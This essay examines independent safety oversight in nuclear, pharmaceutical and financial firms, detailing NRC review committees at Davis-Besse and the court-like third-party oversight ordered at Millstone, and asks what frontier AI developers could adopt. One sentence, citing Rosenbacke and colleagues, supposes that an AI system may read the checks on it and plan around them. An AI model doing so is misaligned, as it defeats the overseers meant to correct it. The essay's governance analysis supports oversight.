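# Independent safety oversight boards in nuclear, pharmaceutical and financial firms, and what AI developers could adopt from them

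## What independent oversight inside a company is

Independent safety oversight is the examination of a company's safety decisions by people who are not responsible for making them. The overseer may be, for example, an internal auditor, a committee of outside experts, or a firm that a regulator orders the company to hire. Nuclear utilities, drug companies and banks all have such overseers, sometimes because the law requires them and sometimes because regulators expect them. Writers on AI governance now ask whether frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, should have them too.

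### Why managers are poor sole judges

The case for an overseer holds even when managers are careful and honest, because the people who decide don't bear all the consequences. When a company holds back a product to investigate a possible fault, it is certain to lose revenue and the manager to miss a target, probably this quarter. If the company goes ahead and the fault is real, much of the harm falls on patients, neighbours or depositors who had no say.

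Suppose a delay would cost a firm $10 million, while going ahead carries a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million, so waiting is better for society as a whole. But if the firm would bear only $500 million of that damage, because the law caps its liability or because it would go bankrupt first, its own expected loss is $5 million, half the cost of the delay. A manager who calculates the risk honestly but considers only the firm's interests would therefore go ahead.

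The manager also supplies the 1 per cent estimate. At 3 per cent, the firm's own expected loss would be $15 million and even a selfish firm would wait, so a little optimism about the odds is enough to change the decision, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is justified. Economists call this a principal–agent problem: one party acts for another, knows more than the other can observe, and wants something slightly different. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) finds a chain of such problems in frontier AI: society relies on governments, governments rely on laboratories, and boards rely on executives. At every link, the people deciding may know more than the people who depend on them, and may have stronger reasons to proceed than to pause.

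Close deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to cut independent checks when those checks should expand. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, discuss this problem for critical software. Checking should expand, whatever the cost, when an undetected error would have serious consequences, the changes are large and the deadline is close.

Managers bear some of the harm from an accident, which can end careers and sink companies, and the people who run a system usually understand it better than outsiders do. These are good reasons to leave managers in charge of day-to-day safety, but weaker reasons to let them be the only judges of it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. The regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people.

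In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, concedes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks more acute. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees but asks why Amodei should set the pace when his company is winning the race.

### The layers of checking

Large companies use several layers of checking. The usual framework for the internal layers is the *Three Lines Model* from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. Its 2020 edition assigns risk work to three "lines". According to Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), most listed companies have adopted the model.

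Line managers, who run the reactor, the clinical trial or the trading desk, are the first line. They are responsible for the risks of that work, and the later lines do not relieve them of that responsibility.

Internal quality, risk and compliance staff make up the second line. They provide expertise, and they monitor and challenge what line managers do. The IIA says second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", regardless of reporting lines, because their advice feeds into management's decisions. A company can make them somewhat more independent by having its risk staff report directly to the board, and the law often requires this in regulated financial institutions.

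Internal audit is the third line. An internal auditor ordinarily checks whether the company's arrangements for keeping a reactor safe work as the board believes they do, not whether the reactor itself is safe. To protect the auditor's judgement, the IIA wants the board to hire and fire the chief auditor, approve the audit plan and its resources, and meet the auditor without management present. Auditors also must not give assurance on anything they run or recently ran.

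The next layer is the independent committee, which has no line of its own in the IIA's scheme and varies more than the other layers. Some committees consist of company directors, who share in the board's authority. Others consist of specialists from outside the management under review. These specialists can study a technical question in more depth than a full board can, but they may have no authority beyond their reputation.

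The board of directors has final authority inside the company. It decides how much risk the company will accept, and it answers to shareholders and others for the result. The regulator is outside the company and has legal powers it can use without the company's agreement. Schuett groups regulators with outside auditors as external assurance providers, and considers them more independent than internal audit.

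Each successive layer of oversight tends to be more independent but to have less first-hand knowledge. A director may see only a slide about a crack that an engineer has examined. The board depends on reports from management and audit, and even a regulator's inspector depends on the company for access and often for the expertise to interpret the findings. A layer that cuts itself off from the people it checks will therefore learn very little. The IIA likewise advises directors in its newsletter, *Tone at the Top* (2026), that auditors should be independent of management without being completely isolated from it.

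The IIA revised its Three Lines Model on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position* page. The revision keeps the three lines, and *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) describes the changes mainly as a fuller treatment of accountability, independence and coordination. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the governance writer Norman Marks complains that the second line now covers any role offering expertise, support, monitoring or challenge, which could include the finance department and even production supervisors. He also doubts that the model would change any decision a board makes. That seems too harsh for a company with no internal audit, but he is right that a team's label is little guide to whether the team can contradict the people it checks.

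### Independence of persons, position and money

Whether it can depends on three separate kinds of independence.

Independence of persons means that the people overseeing a company have no financial or career ties to it, such as shares, a consulting contract, a past job there or hopes of a future one. This is hard to achieve in a young field with few experts. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that the people able to supervise an AI laboratory have often worked for one, or will. They propose that supervisors declare their interests, serve fixed terms and observe a waiting period before working for the laboratory.

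An overseer has independence of position when it reports to a person or body that can act on its findings and is outside the management under review. An auditor who reports to the board has this independence, but one who reports to the head of the division being audited does not, however honest the auditor is.

An overseer is financially independent if its pay does not depend on pleasing the company, even if the company provides the money. Some bank supervisors, for example, are funded by a levy on banks, and a bank that dislikes a finding cannot stop the levy. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, had no such protection. Enron paid it millions of dollars, and it signed off on Enron's accounts before both firms collapsed.

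An overseer can easily have one kind of independence without the others. A retired engineer with no ties to a utility, whose memos go to the plant manager, has independence of persons but not of position. A consultancy that reports to the board, but whose contract comes up for renewal every year, has independence of position but not of money. Internal auditors also have independence of position, but the company pays their salaries and they may want a promotion there. Schuett warns that senior management can capture them.

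The closest published parallel is a NASA programme in which a separate team checks critical software. NASA's *IV&V Overview* takes its definition of independence from the engineering association IEEE. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation chooses what to test, how and when. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checking budget. These two match position and money fairly well. The third kind, technical independence, concerns judgement and means that the checkers use their own expertise to assess the product. It does not cover personal ties, which matter a good deal when a company picks its overseers from a small circle of specialists. NASA also observes that most of its projects consider ordinary checking sufficient and do not recognise what independence adds, roughly as one would expect given their incentives.

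### Advice and binding power

An overseer with all three kinds of independence may still be unable to stop anything. Advisory power is the power to recommend; the company may refuse. Binding power is the power to decide, so that the company must comply whether or not it agrees. Rosenbacke and colleagues build their argument on this difference. They separate the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and they argue that outsiders at most AI laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot halt anything. Their remedy is a supervisor inside each laboratory with authority over a short published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a set size. (Three of the four authors work on tools for the sort of decision review they recommend, as they disclose.)

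The internal audit profession takes the opposite view. In the IIA's model, auditors protect their independence by not making management decisions. Someone who blocked a product last month has a stake in that decision and is badly placed to judge whether it was right. This is a real drawback of binding power, though perhaps a smaller one than it looks. The power to stop work is narrower than the power to manage it, and a company can have a different body review the stops. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for a fast right of appeal and a record of when the supervisor chose not to act. They also accept that a threshold set too low will interrupt safe work.

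Many oversight arrangements fall between giving advice and having the power to compel. Advice carries weight if a refusal to follow it automatically goes to someone who can compel the company to act, or if the company must publish its reasons for refusing. Bank supervisors can ask questions, issue warnings, give orders and, as a last resort, withdraw a bank's licence. They use the milder measures constantly and the last resort hardly ever. The milder measures work because bankers believe the supervisor would use the strongest one if necessary, but that belief can fade. The Swiss regulator FINMA had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse, used many of them and voiced concerns for years. It never used the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend.

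### Five questions for any overseer

These distinctions come down to five questions that one can put to any arrangement, in any industry:

1. Who appoints the overseer, and who pays? The power to dismiss belongs here too, since an overseer whom managers can remove at will has little independence left.
2. What can the overseer see? Raw records and private conversations with staff are worth more than summaries that management has prepared.
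3. What can the overseer do? The answer may be to advise, to publish, to escalate or to stop.
4. To whom does the overseer report, and can that person or body act?
5. What happens when the company ignores the overseer? If nothing happens, the other answers matter much less.

The last question is the hardest to answer from documents. A charter can grant an overseer access and a reporting line, but only a disagreement shows whether the company respects them, so past disagreements are the most useful evidence.

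### Why AI developers look to nuclear plants, drug trials and banks

In the nuclear industry, a utility's offsite safety review committee, made up of senior experts from outside a plant's management, reviews the plant's safety. In drug development, a data and safety monitoring board reviews a clinical trial's results as they accumulate and advises whether to continue, change or stop the trial. In banking, a risk committee of the board of directors oversees risks across the whole bank.

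People who design oversight for AI developers study these industries partly because they face similar conditions. The work is technically difficult, the company knows far more about it than the public does, and there is money to be made by moving quickly. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) even calls mandatory outside oversight standard practice for safety-critical systems under commercial pressure, citing aviation, medicines and financial audit. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a body of work that treats agencies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as possible blueprints. Schuett gives a more practical reason, which is that developers may have to invent new techniques for controlling their models, but companies elsewhere have already worked out how to organise risk management, and he sees no sense in "reinventing the wheel".

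Another motive for oversight is to put safeguards in place before a disaster forces them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the United States required approval of new drugs before sale only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, which killed more than 100 people. Regulation can also come about without a disaster. Aviation leaders championed the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aircraft would never reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards.

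Some AI developers have already committed to similar oversight. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Most of this list matches the Three Lines Model. The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had already found that most AI providers had documented no mechanism for separating the people who assess risks from the people who decide.

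It is uncertain how far the older arrangements will carry over to AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who collected fifty such mechanisms from other fields, note that each developed around something slower than frontier AI, usually within one country, and for harms that people could describe in advance and mostly undo. They add that an AI system, unlike a reactor or a loan book, may be able to read the check and plan around it.

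## Safety review committees at US nuclear utilities

The offsite committees that review safety at US nuclear plants go by various names. Davis-Besse in Ohio had a Company Nuclear Review Board, Millstone in Connecticut had a Nuclear Review Board, and the owner of Palisades in Michigan calls its version a Nuclear Safety Review Board. "Offsite" only means away from the plant, so a committee made up entirely of the utility's own employees could satisfy the usual rules.

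### How the requirement reached the licence

The requirement for a safety review committee arose indirectly. NRC regulations require each plant to have a quality assurance programme that meets 18 criteria. One criterion, described in the NRC's *Quality Assurance Program Description* (2015), is regular audits by people with no direct responsibility for the area they audit. This is much less than a requirement for a standing committee with a quorum.

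The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, set out the details of independent review in a draft standard on managing operating plants. The regulator endorsed the draft in what it then called Safety Guide 33. According to that guide, the draft called for independent reviewers to examine abnormal occurrences and report to management with recommendations for preventing a recurrence. The draft became the standard ANSI N18.7 in 1972. A combined edition followed in 1976, and the NRC endorsed it in February 1978 through Regulatory Guide 1.33, according to the American Nuclear Society.

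A regulatory guide describes one acceptable way of meeting a regulation, and a utility may propose another. This is still true of the current guide, in which the NRC endorses the standard's 2012 edition. The committee's rules became binding only when they went into a plant's technical specifications, the appendix to the operating licence that sets the plant's operating limits. The appendix's section on administrative controls listed the committee's membership, meetings and duties, and a utility that wanted to change any of them had to ask the NRC to amend the licence.

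### Members and meetings

Davis-Besse's rules for its safety review committee are a good example because NRC staff checked them against the agency's standard wording before approving them. The NRC's *Amendment No. 99 to Facility Operating License No. NPF-3* (1987) required the committee to have a chairman and at least four other members. Each needed a degree in engineering or physical science, or equivalent experience, plus five years of technical experience, including at least three in the fields the committee covered. The committee had to meet at least quarterly in the first year after fuel loading and at least every six months after that. The chairman could call in consultants.

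Only a minority of members could have line responsibility for operating the plant. The same limit applied to the quorum, which was the chairman and at least half of the members. Without the limit on the quorum, a company could have appointed a balanced committee and then scheduled meetings when mainly the plant's own staff were free.

A draft of the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2006), the manual that NRC staff use to judge applications for new plants, describes much the same committee. It has at least five members, only a minority of them from the plant's operating organisation, and it meets at least twice a year once the plant is in routine operation. The draft also requires the committee to report to a level of management above the plant manager.

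These rules are strong on expertise and reasonably strong on keeping line managers in a minority. They have no provision on bonuses, shareholdings or past jobs at the plant, and no member has to come from outside the company. (Diablo Canyon in California, where state officials appoint a separate committee, is an exception.)

### What the Davis-Besse committee examined

The committee oversaw audits and reviewed proposed licence changes, violations that mattered for nuclear safety, significant operating abnormalities and every event the company had to report to the NRC. It also read the minutes of the Station Review Board, the plant's in-house committee.

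A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, lets a utility change its plant or procedures without asking the NRC first, unless the change raises what the rule used to call an "unreviewed safety question". The utility decides for itself whether a change raises one. The safety review committee at Davis-Besse checked those decisions to verify that the company had not wrongly exempted itself from NRC review. It also reviewed proposed changes that did raise such a question.

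The audits were the work of others, under the committee's oversight. A page of the licence that the company marked up and filed with the NRC in 1985 gives the longest permitted gap between them:

| Subject of the audit | At least every |
|---|---|
| Results of actions to correct deficiencies that affect nuclear safety | 6 months |
| Compliance with the technical specifications and licence conditions | 12 months |
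| Performance, training and qualifications of the whole station staff | 12 months |
| Emergency plan and security plan | 12 months |
| Fire protection, by qualified offsite staff or an outside firm | 12 months |
| Activities under the quality assurance programme | 24 months |
| Fire protection programme and its procedures | 24 months |
| Fire protection, by a qualified outside consultant | 36 months |

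Corrective actions came up for review most often, which seems the right priority. Recording a fault is no use if nobody fixes it, and the people who closed the job are badly placed to notice that it wasn't fixed. Fire protection is the only subject for which the list requires a reviewer from outside the company, and only once every three years.

The committee could also add any other area it thought appropriate, so management could not keep a subject off the agenda by leaving it off the list. Millstone's licence had nearly the same text, according to a page filed with the NRC in 1994, but also let the executive vice president for nuclear add subjects.

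### Who received the findings

The licence authorised the committee only to "report to and advise" an executive on these matters. That clause did not require the executive to agree, to give reasons for refusing or to tell the NRC about a disagreement.

Toledo Edison's *Application for Amendment to Facility Operating License No. NPF-3* (1985), submitted to the NRC in July, proposed that the safety review committee at its Davis-Besse plant report to the senior vice president for nuclear instead of the president and chief operating officer. The committee had reported to the president because the company's vice presidents used to sit on it, so it needed to report to someone above them. The vice presidents left the committee under a licence amendment of November 1984, which separated management from the committee's duties. On 1 July 1985 the president retired and the company created the senior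 vice president's post, which reported directly to the chairman and chief executive.

Toledo Edison described its request as "administrative only", with no effect on safety, and said it matched the standard wording for plants with the same make of reactor. The proposal had some merit, because a nuclear executive can understand a technical finding without a briefing, and this one had direct access to the top of the company. But he was also responsible for the nuclear side of the business, so the committee would be reporting on the plant to the person in charge of it. Joe Williams Jr., who held the post, signed the application himself. The committee's membership had become somewhat more independent when the vice presidents left, but eight months later the company proposed to make its reporting line somewhat less so.

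The 1987 amendment went further in the same direction. Until then, the licence had listed nine positions whose holders made up the committee. The NRC replaced the list with the qualifications described above and let the senior vice president for nuclear choose the members. Its staff noted that this post was not yet in the licence and said they would review the reorganisation separately. They liked the flexibility, reasonably, since a job title is poor proof of expertise. But an executive who chooses his own reviewers can choose agreeable ones, which is harder when the licence assigns seats by position.

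The Davis-Besse committee had good access to information but did poorly on almost everything else covered by the five questions in the previous section. The company's nuclear chief appointed the committee, it could only advise, and the licence clause on its authority set no consequence for ignoring the committee.

### Safety engineers on site after Three Mile Island

The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led the American Nuclear Society to revise its standard and the NRC to introduce another kind of reviewer, the independent safety engineering group.

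Technical specifications for the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, filed with the NRC in 1982, called for a group of at least five engineers who would work full time on site and have no other job. They were to look for ways to make Seabrook safer by studying how the plant was running and reading NRC notices, industry advisories and the reports that utilities file after incidents. They were also to verify that staff carried out plant activities correctly and to reduce human error as far as practical. The group was to send detailed recommendations to the nuclear services manager.

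Five engineers who walked through the plant every day would notice a workaround or a sticking valve, while a committee that met twice a year depended largely on what reached its agenda. But the engineers had less standing. They reported to a manager well below the executive who heard from the committee, and their careers presumably depended on the company.

The Seabrook page also exempted the group's members from any "sign-off function", so no job had to wait for their signature. This protects their judgement, as it does an internal auditor's. But a manager in a hurry could hear the group's objection and go ahead with the work anyway.

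### Out of the licence

In 1995 the NRC told all reactor licence holders that they could move the rules on reviews, audits and safety engineering groups from the licence to their quality assurance plans (*Relocation of Technical Specification Administrative Controls Related to Quality Assurance*). Utilities had been asking for this because a reorganisation could force them to apply for a licence amendment, as Toledo Edison had done over one job title. The applications also took up NRC staff time.

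The move weakened the rules without removing them, because a utility still needed NRC approval to reduce a commitment in its plan. But the letter let utilities schedule audits based on each area's performance, with at most two years between them. Audits of corrective actions, which Davis-Besse had to do every six months, could in principle now be 24 months apart. The NRC still required a visit by an outside fire consultant every three years. Davis-Besse moved its audit list out of the technical specifications in February 2000, under the NRC's *Issuance of Amendment* (2000).

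In October 2003, Nuclear Management Company, which operated six plants in the Midwest, proposed that its offsite committee stop acting as an independent review body. Each plant's own operating review committee would take over most of the reviews, and the company's nuclear oversight organisation would do the rest. The NRC asked for more information in 2004. That November, the company added a promise of at least one independent review a year at each site, on a subject that deserved special attention. The NRC accepted the revised proposal in its *Approval of Nuclear Management Company Request for a Reduction in Commitment* (2005).

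The approval relies on ANSI N18.7's definition of independence. Under the 1976 standard, a review is independent if the reviewers have no direct responsibility for the work they review. They may be a committee, a department or individual staff members, as long as they are sufficiently free of cost and schedule pressure, so an offsite committee was only one way to comply. The company committed to replacing any voting member of the plant committee who was responsible for the item under review and likely to have a conflict, and the NRC found this sufficient.

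Replacing a committee member who has a conflict of interest provides only limited independence, because everyone at a plant faces the same schedule pressure. If a repair will extend a shutdown by two weeks, the maintenance manager and the operations manager both feel that pressure, whoever is responsible for the repair. People at headquarters feel it too, though less directly.

The yearly review has a different weakness, which is that plant and corporate managers choose its subject, timing and team. The team must be independent of the work it examines and can include outside consultants, but managers will sensibly choose problems they already know about. An offsite committee with a fixed list of subjects and the right to add to it had a better chance of finding a problem that management had not recognised. The NRC concluded that the yearly review "strengthened" the requirements, but the subject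 line of its letter describes the change as a reduction in commitment.

The decision mattered well beyond the six plants it covered, because NRC rules let another utility adopt an approved alternative if the reasons for the approval apply to its own plant. The agency wrote that other utilities could use its evaluation for this purpose. By 2006 the NRC's draft review plan let applicants for new plants choose between the traditional committee and an arrangement based on the Nuclear Management Company decision. The 2015 edition lists 22 areas for NRC staff to examine, which include audits but no longer include independent review, though the plan still relies on Regulatory Guide 1.33.

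### The 2016 efficiency bulletin

In 2016 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the utilities' trade association, issued an efficiency bulletin, *Streamlined Use of Off-Site Review Committee*, which proposed changes in three phases. The first phase would remove the formal licensing requirement for the committee. The later phases would scale the committee to what a utility needs to meet the standards of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, particularly INPO's "Corporate Independent Oversight" objective.

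The institute argues that utilities could then plan and target the committee's work better, and the Davis-Besse list makes this plausible. A committee of five that meets twice a year and must review every reportable event, every relevant safety evaluation and another committee's minutes has little time to think hard about any of them. The plant's in-house committee has also already reviewed much of the material. A companion bulletin, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Optimized Corporate Oversight and Assessment*, targets this kind of duplication across all corporate oversight. Supporters can add that a licence requirement ensures that a board meets but not that it is vigilant, since the Davis-Besse board missed a corroding reactor.

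A fixed list of review subjects is a burden, but it ensures that a committee required to review every violation sees the embarrassing ones. If the committee reviews only targeted subjects, someone has to choose them, and that may well be the management under review. Duplication is also partly the purpose of an independent check, because a second group that reads the same event report may disagree with the first.

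Enforcement is the larger worry. The NRC can act against a utility that breaches its licence or its quality assurance commitments, but INPO's objectives are not NRC requirements. A utility that let its committee weaken would answer to other utilities, through INPO, rather than to a public authority. It could also shrink the committee when money is short, which is probably when the committee is most useful.

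The first phase was a smaller change than it sounds. The NRC had accepted the principle eleven years earlier, and a utility that could show the 2005 reasoning applied to its plants already had a way to drop the committee as its formal reviewer. The bulletin added a replacement standard from a private body. Removing the overlap but keeping a short mandatory list (for example, violations, reportable events and corrective actions) would have addressed most of the complaint at less risk.

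### INPO's reviews

US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO sends teams to examine how a plant runs, and each team includes people who do the same work at other companies. A visiting shift manager knows how to recognize slipping standards in a control room, while a headquarters committee may not.

Holtec, the owner of Palisades, says INPO answered more than six requests for help in preparing the plant to run again, with team members from many US operators. Holtec called INPO's assessments "critically important and intrusive". Because Holtec asked for the visits, its praise is weak evidence of how tough they were, but it does show that peer review reaches working-level staff.

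Peer reviewers have no stake in the host plant's budget, but they do have a stake in its safety, because an accident anywhere could turn the public and the regulator against every operator. However, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) belongs to the industry and cannot shut down a reactor. It gives a utility's management an informed second opinion, but it generally keeps its plant evaluations confidential, so the public usually cannot find out what the reviewers found or whether the company acted on it.

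### The Palisades board

Palisades shows that a utility may still want a review board after two decades of looser rules. The plant, then under an earlier operator, was one of the six in the 2005 decision. It later shut down, and Holtec is bringing it back into service. *Regulatory approvals pave way for Palisades restart* (World Nuclear News, 2025) reports that in 2025 the NRC approved reinstating programmes from before the shutdown, including quality assurance.

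On 20 July 2026 Holtec named a new chief nuclear officer, Fadi Diya, and the members of a Nuclear Safety Review Board that it would establish on 3 August. A newsletter from Holtec (2025) had already mentioned a completed Nuclear Safety Review Board audit. The new board's timing was sensible, because the traditional rules called for the most frequent meetings just after fuel loading, and the American Nuclear Society's *Palisades* (2026) reports that plant staff had begun loading fuel by the end of August.

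Holtec's *Palisades’ Safety Leadership Team Established in Preparation for the Plant’s Restart* (2026) presents the board and the chief nuclear officer as one "safety leadership team" of nuclear industry leaders. This may just be a newsletter's phrasing. But the chief nuclear officer runs the operation that the board exists to question, and a board that sees itself as part of his team will find it harder to tell him he is wrong. Diya came to the job from Ameren Missouri, where he had been chief nuclear officer, and from his own consultancy to the nuclear industry. The field is so small that a company looking for experienced reviewers will often be choosing among its executives' former colleagues and clients.

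The NRC has also watched Palisades unusually closely. It set up a special panel, described on its *Palisades Nuclear Plant* page, to coordinate licensing and inspection for the restart, and Holtec counted about 20 NRC inspections in the run-up. Ordinary operating plants rely on the NRC's baseline inspection programme, which covers every reactor. If the NRC cuts that programme, INPO and whatever review the utility has kept will have to find more of the problems. A committee that meets twice a year cannot replace on-site inspectors, who can open a cabinet or watch a test, and it has no power to order a repair.

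## Millstone: an outside overseer ordered by the regulator

Reviewers repeatedly found that managers at Millstone, a three-reactor site in Waterford, Connecticut, tended to punish staff who raised safety concerns. The company that ran the plant, Northeast Nuclear Energy, repeatedly failed to correct the problem. In 1996 the NRC ordered it to hire an outside organisation to oversee the correction, a step that an NRC official later called unprecedented.

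### Five years of the same findings

Callan (1998), in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, traces the warnings back to August 1991, when a task group at the parent company, Northeast Utilities, blamed a lack of respect and trust between employees and managers. In May 1995 an outside firm reported that the culture of the 1980s had not completely disappeared. In January 1996 an internal team found many of the same problems. It said they had lasted because the company had never carried out the earlier recommendations in a coordinated way and because its managers were generally unable to admit that they were wrong.

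Workers took their complaints to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead of the company. The NRC received an average of 42 allegations a year about Millstone, according to its *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1996), and its staff concluded that the company's programme for handling concerns did not work. A special NRC group reviewed ten years of cases. Callan, then the NRC's most senior staff official, observed that the company already knew about everything the group found.

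Millstone already had a review board, an NRC-approved quality assurance programme and a series of special studies. The NRC had also confirmed many of the workers' complaints and cited the company for violations, with little effect. For five years, the company faced few consequences for ignoring its overseers.

The company shut Unit 1 for refuelling in November 1995. It shut Unit 2 in February 1996 because debris could have plugged valves in an emergency cooling system, and Unit 3 in March because some containment valves did not meet NRC requirements. In June the NRC moved all three to a watch-list category in which reactors need the commissioners' permission to restart, which gave the agency much more leverage than another citation would have.

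### Two orders

The NRC's order of 14 August 1996 dealt with equipment and its documentation. Inspectors had found that the plant did not match its safety analysis, the document that describes how it should be built and run. The order required the company to find and correct such mismatches, and an outside contractor to verify the work by re-examining selected systems.

Parsons, the contractor at Unit 2, confirmed 75 discrepancies of low safety significance, compared with 22 at Unit 3. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Meeting on Status of Third Party Oversight* (1999) records a company vice-president giving the commissioners these figures. He said the gap was partly because Parsons had started before the company finished its own review. Parsons confirmed no discrepancies in the two more serious categories.

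The order of 24 October 1996 dealt with how managers treated people. It was based on the idea of a safety-conscious work environment, which the NRC had set out in a policy statement that May. In such an environment, employees feel free to take concerns to their managers and to the NRC without fear of retaliation. Managers promptly review those concerns, rank them by importance to safety, resolve them and tell the employee what happened.

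The second half of that definition matters because, as Hubert Miller, who ran the NRC's regional office, told the commissioners in 1999, people start to censor themselves when the problems they report don't get fixed. A company could therefore stop all retaliation and its staff might still not report problems.

### The terms of the October order

The October order covered nearly every point on which the Davis-Besse committee was weak, and its terms were stricter than those the NRC later set for Davis-Besse in 2004. It gave Northeast Nuclear Energy 60 days to write a plan for handling employees' concerns and preventing retaliation, and 30 days to propose an independent third party to oversee the plan.

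The company chose and paid the overseer, but the NRC had to approve the choice. The overseer then had to write its own work plan, which also needed NRC approval before it took effect. The NRC promised to publish both plans and to hold at least one public meeting on them. The company therefore could not choose a lenient reviewer or limit the review to subjects that suited it without the NRC's agreement.

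Members of the overseer's team had to have no previous direct involvement in the Millstone activities under review. This narrow test stopped people from checking their own work, but it allowed long careers in the nuclear industry and did not mention money.

The team was to have "unfettered site access" once its members had met the NRC's normal entry requirements. Its job was to observe, review technical decisions, survey employees and, where necessary, conduct its own investigations of alleged harassment. Its work had to cover every activity at Millstone that the NRC regulated.

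The overseer had to send its reports to the company and the NRC at the same time, at least once a quarter. A company that sees criticism first can try to persuade the reviewer to drop it before the regulator learns of it. Northeast Nuclear Energy also had to respond to every recommendation, even if it disagreed.

Under the order, the overseer was to encourage a worker who brought it a safety allegation to report it to the company or, failing that, to the NRC. If the worker refused both, the overseer had to accept the allegation, pass it directly to the NRC and limit who learned the worker's name. It could not keep the name from the NRC, which might have bothered a worker who distrusted the agency.

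Finally, no Millstone reactor could restart until the company had taken the required steps. The oversight had no end date and would continue until the company's performance satisfied the NRC that the original conditions no longer existed. Under these terms the overseer could only advise, but the NRC, which received its advice, could keep all three reactors shut.

### How Little Harbor did the work

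The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants in letters dated December 1996 to February 1997. NRC staff read the team's résumés, interviewed each member at length by telephone, and asked Little Harbor and the company to certify under oath that the team was financially independent of Northeast Nuclear Energy. The staff gave conditional approval in April 1997 and full approval in August.

The team's leader, John Beck, had chaired a review team at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, and another member had coordinated the employee concerns programme at the South Texas Project. Billie Garde, another leading member, had spent 15 years watching how the NRC handled harassment complaints and had often criticised it. Her presence probably helped the team gain the trust of workers who trusted neither the company nor the NRC.

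According to Callan, Little Harbor judged the plant against 12 attributes of a strong safety culture. It used programme reviews, its staff's observations at the site and structured interviews with a cross-section of the workforce (239 people in the summer of 1997 and 298 in February 1998). It then rated each attribute on a colour scale from red (a significant weakness) through three shades of yellow to green (world class). A rating of red or "yellow minus" was not good enough for a restart.

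In May 1997 Little Harbor reported that the company's plan did not cover everything in the order and had no clear criteria for success. In July it found that the employee concerns programme was breaking its own rules and that some workers had lost confidence in the programme.

That summer the company disciplined training staff and took action against two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves. Little Harbor investigated both episodes as possible retaliation. The company reversed its action against the contractors and created a board of managers to review proposed discipline before it took effect. The board handled more than 734 cases in 1998.

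Between May 1997 and March 1998, Little Harbor made about 111 recommendations, all at public meetings. By 1 April 1998, the company had responded to all but the four newest. Little Harbor fully accepted 43 of the responses and accepted another 24 subject to monitoring, but the other 40 needed further evaluation. The duty to respond kept recommendations from being ignored, but the responses often led to further argument.

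The NRC also reviewed the overseer's own work. Little Harbor's first quarterly report mostly referred readers to slides from earlier meetings, and NRC staff judged it less detailed than the plan required. Little Harbor also did not formally track the company's responses to its recommendations until early 1998. It corrected both problems, and Callan's overall assessment was strongly favourable.

### What changed

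The clearest figures in Callan's paper compare the allegations that workers took to the NRC with the concerns they took to the company:

| | 1996 | 1997 | January–February 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegations to the NRC | 71 | 74 | 10 |
| Concerns to the company | 96 | 199 | 47 |

The NRC received 74 allegations about Millstone in 1997, the most for any US nuclear site. Concerns raised with the company had doubled, so workers were taking nearly three problems to their employer for each one they took to the regulator, up from about four for every three. NRC staff argued, probably correctly, that a company that urges people to speak up should expect more complaints for a while. By January 1999, the NRC was receiving less than one allegation a month.

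Surveys supported this. The company's vice-president for human services told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that 96 per cent of respondents in December 1998 thought their immediate supervisor was interested in hearing their safety concerns, and about 91 per cent thought the company followed concerns up promptly. About 83 per cent of people who had used the employee concerns programme said they would use it again. The programme's average time to resolve a case fell from more than 50 days in the first half of 1998 to under 32 in the second.

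These were the company's own surveys, and employees knew that their answers could affect whether the plant ran. Little Harbor's share of the improvement is also hard to determine, because new managers had arrived in late 1996 and the employee concerns programme had grown from three or four full-time staff to about 25. Little Harbor remarked on the extraordinary resources the company was devoting to the problem. The best evidence of the overseer's contribution is the list of specific faults it found and the company then fixed.

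The NRC came to depend on this work. Helen Pastis, who led the agency's evaluations, told the commissioners that her team had talked to employees but had not interviewed a statistically useful sample, because Little Harbor had done so. Shirley Jackson, the NRC's chairman, was unhappy with this, since Little Harbor would be working for the company once the order ended. She told the staff to inspect a plant's working environment as rigorously as its engineering.

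### The 12-month bar on future work

Little Harbor's contract barred it from working at any Northeast Utilities plant for 12 months after the order closed. Travers (1999) explains in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* that the ban was meant to keep the firm from writing overly positive reports in the hope of future work. The sworn statements about financial independence couldn't remove this incentive, because a reviewer with no current ties to a company can still hope to work for it later.

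In December 1998 the company told the NRC that it wanted to keep using Little Harbor for periodic assessments after the order closed, which meant removing the bar. NRC staff did not object. Travers, who had succeeded Callan, wrote that Little Harbor had been "appropriately independent and critical" for 20 months and that local residents trusted it. Several of them had asked for it to stay.

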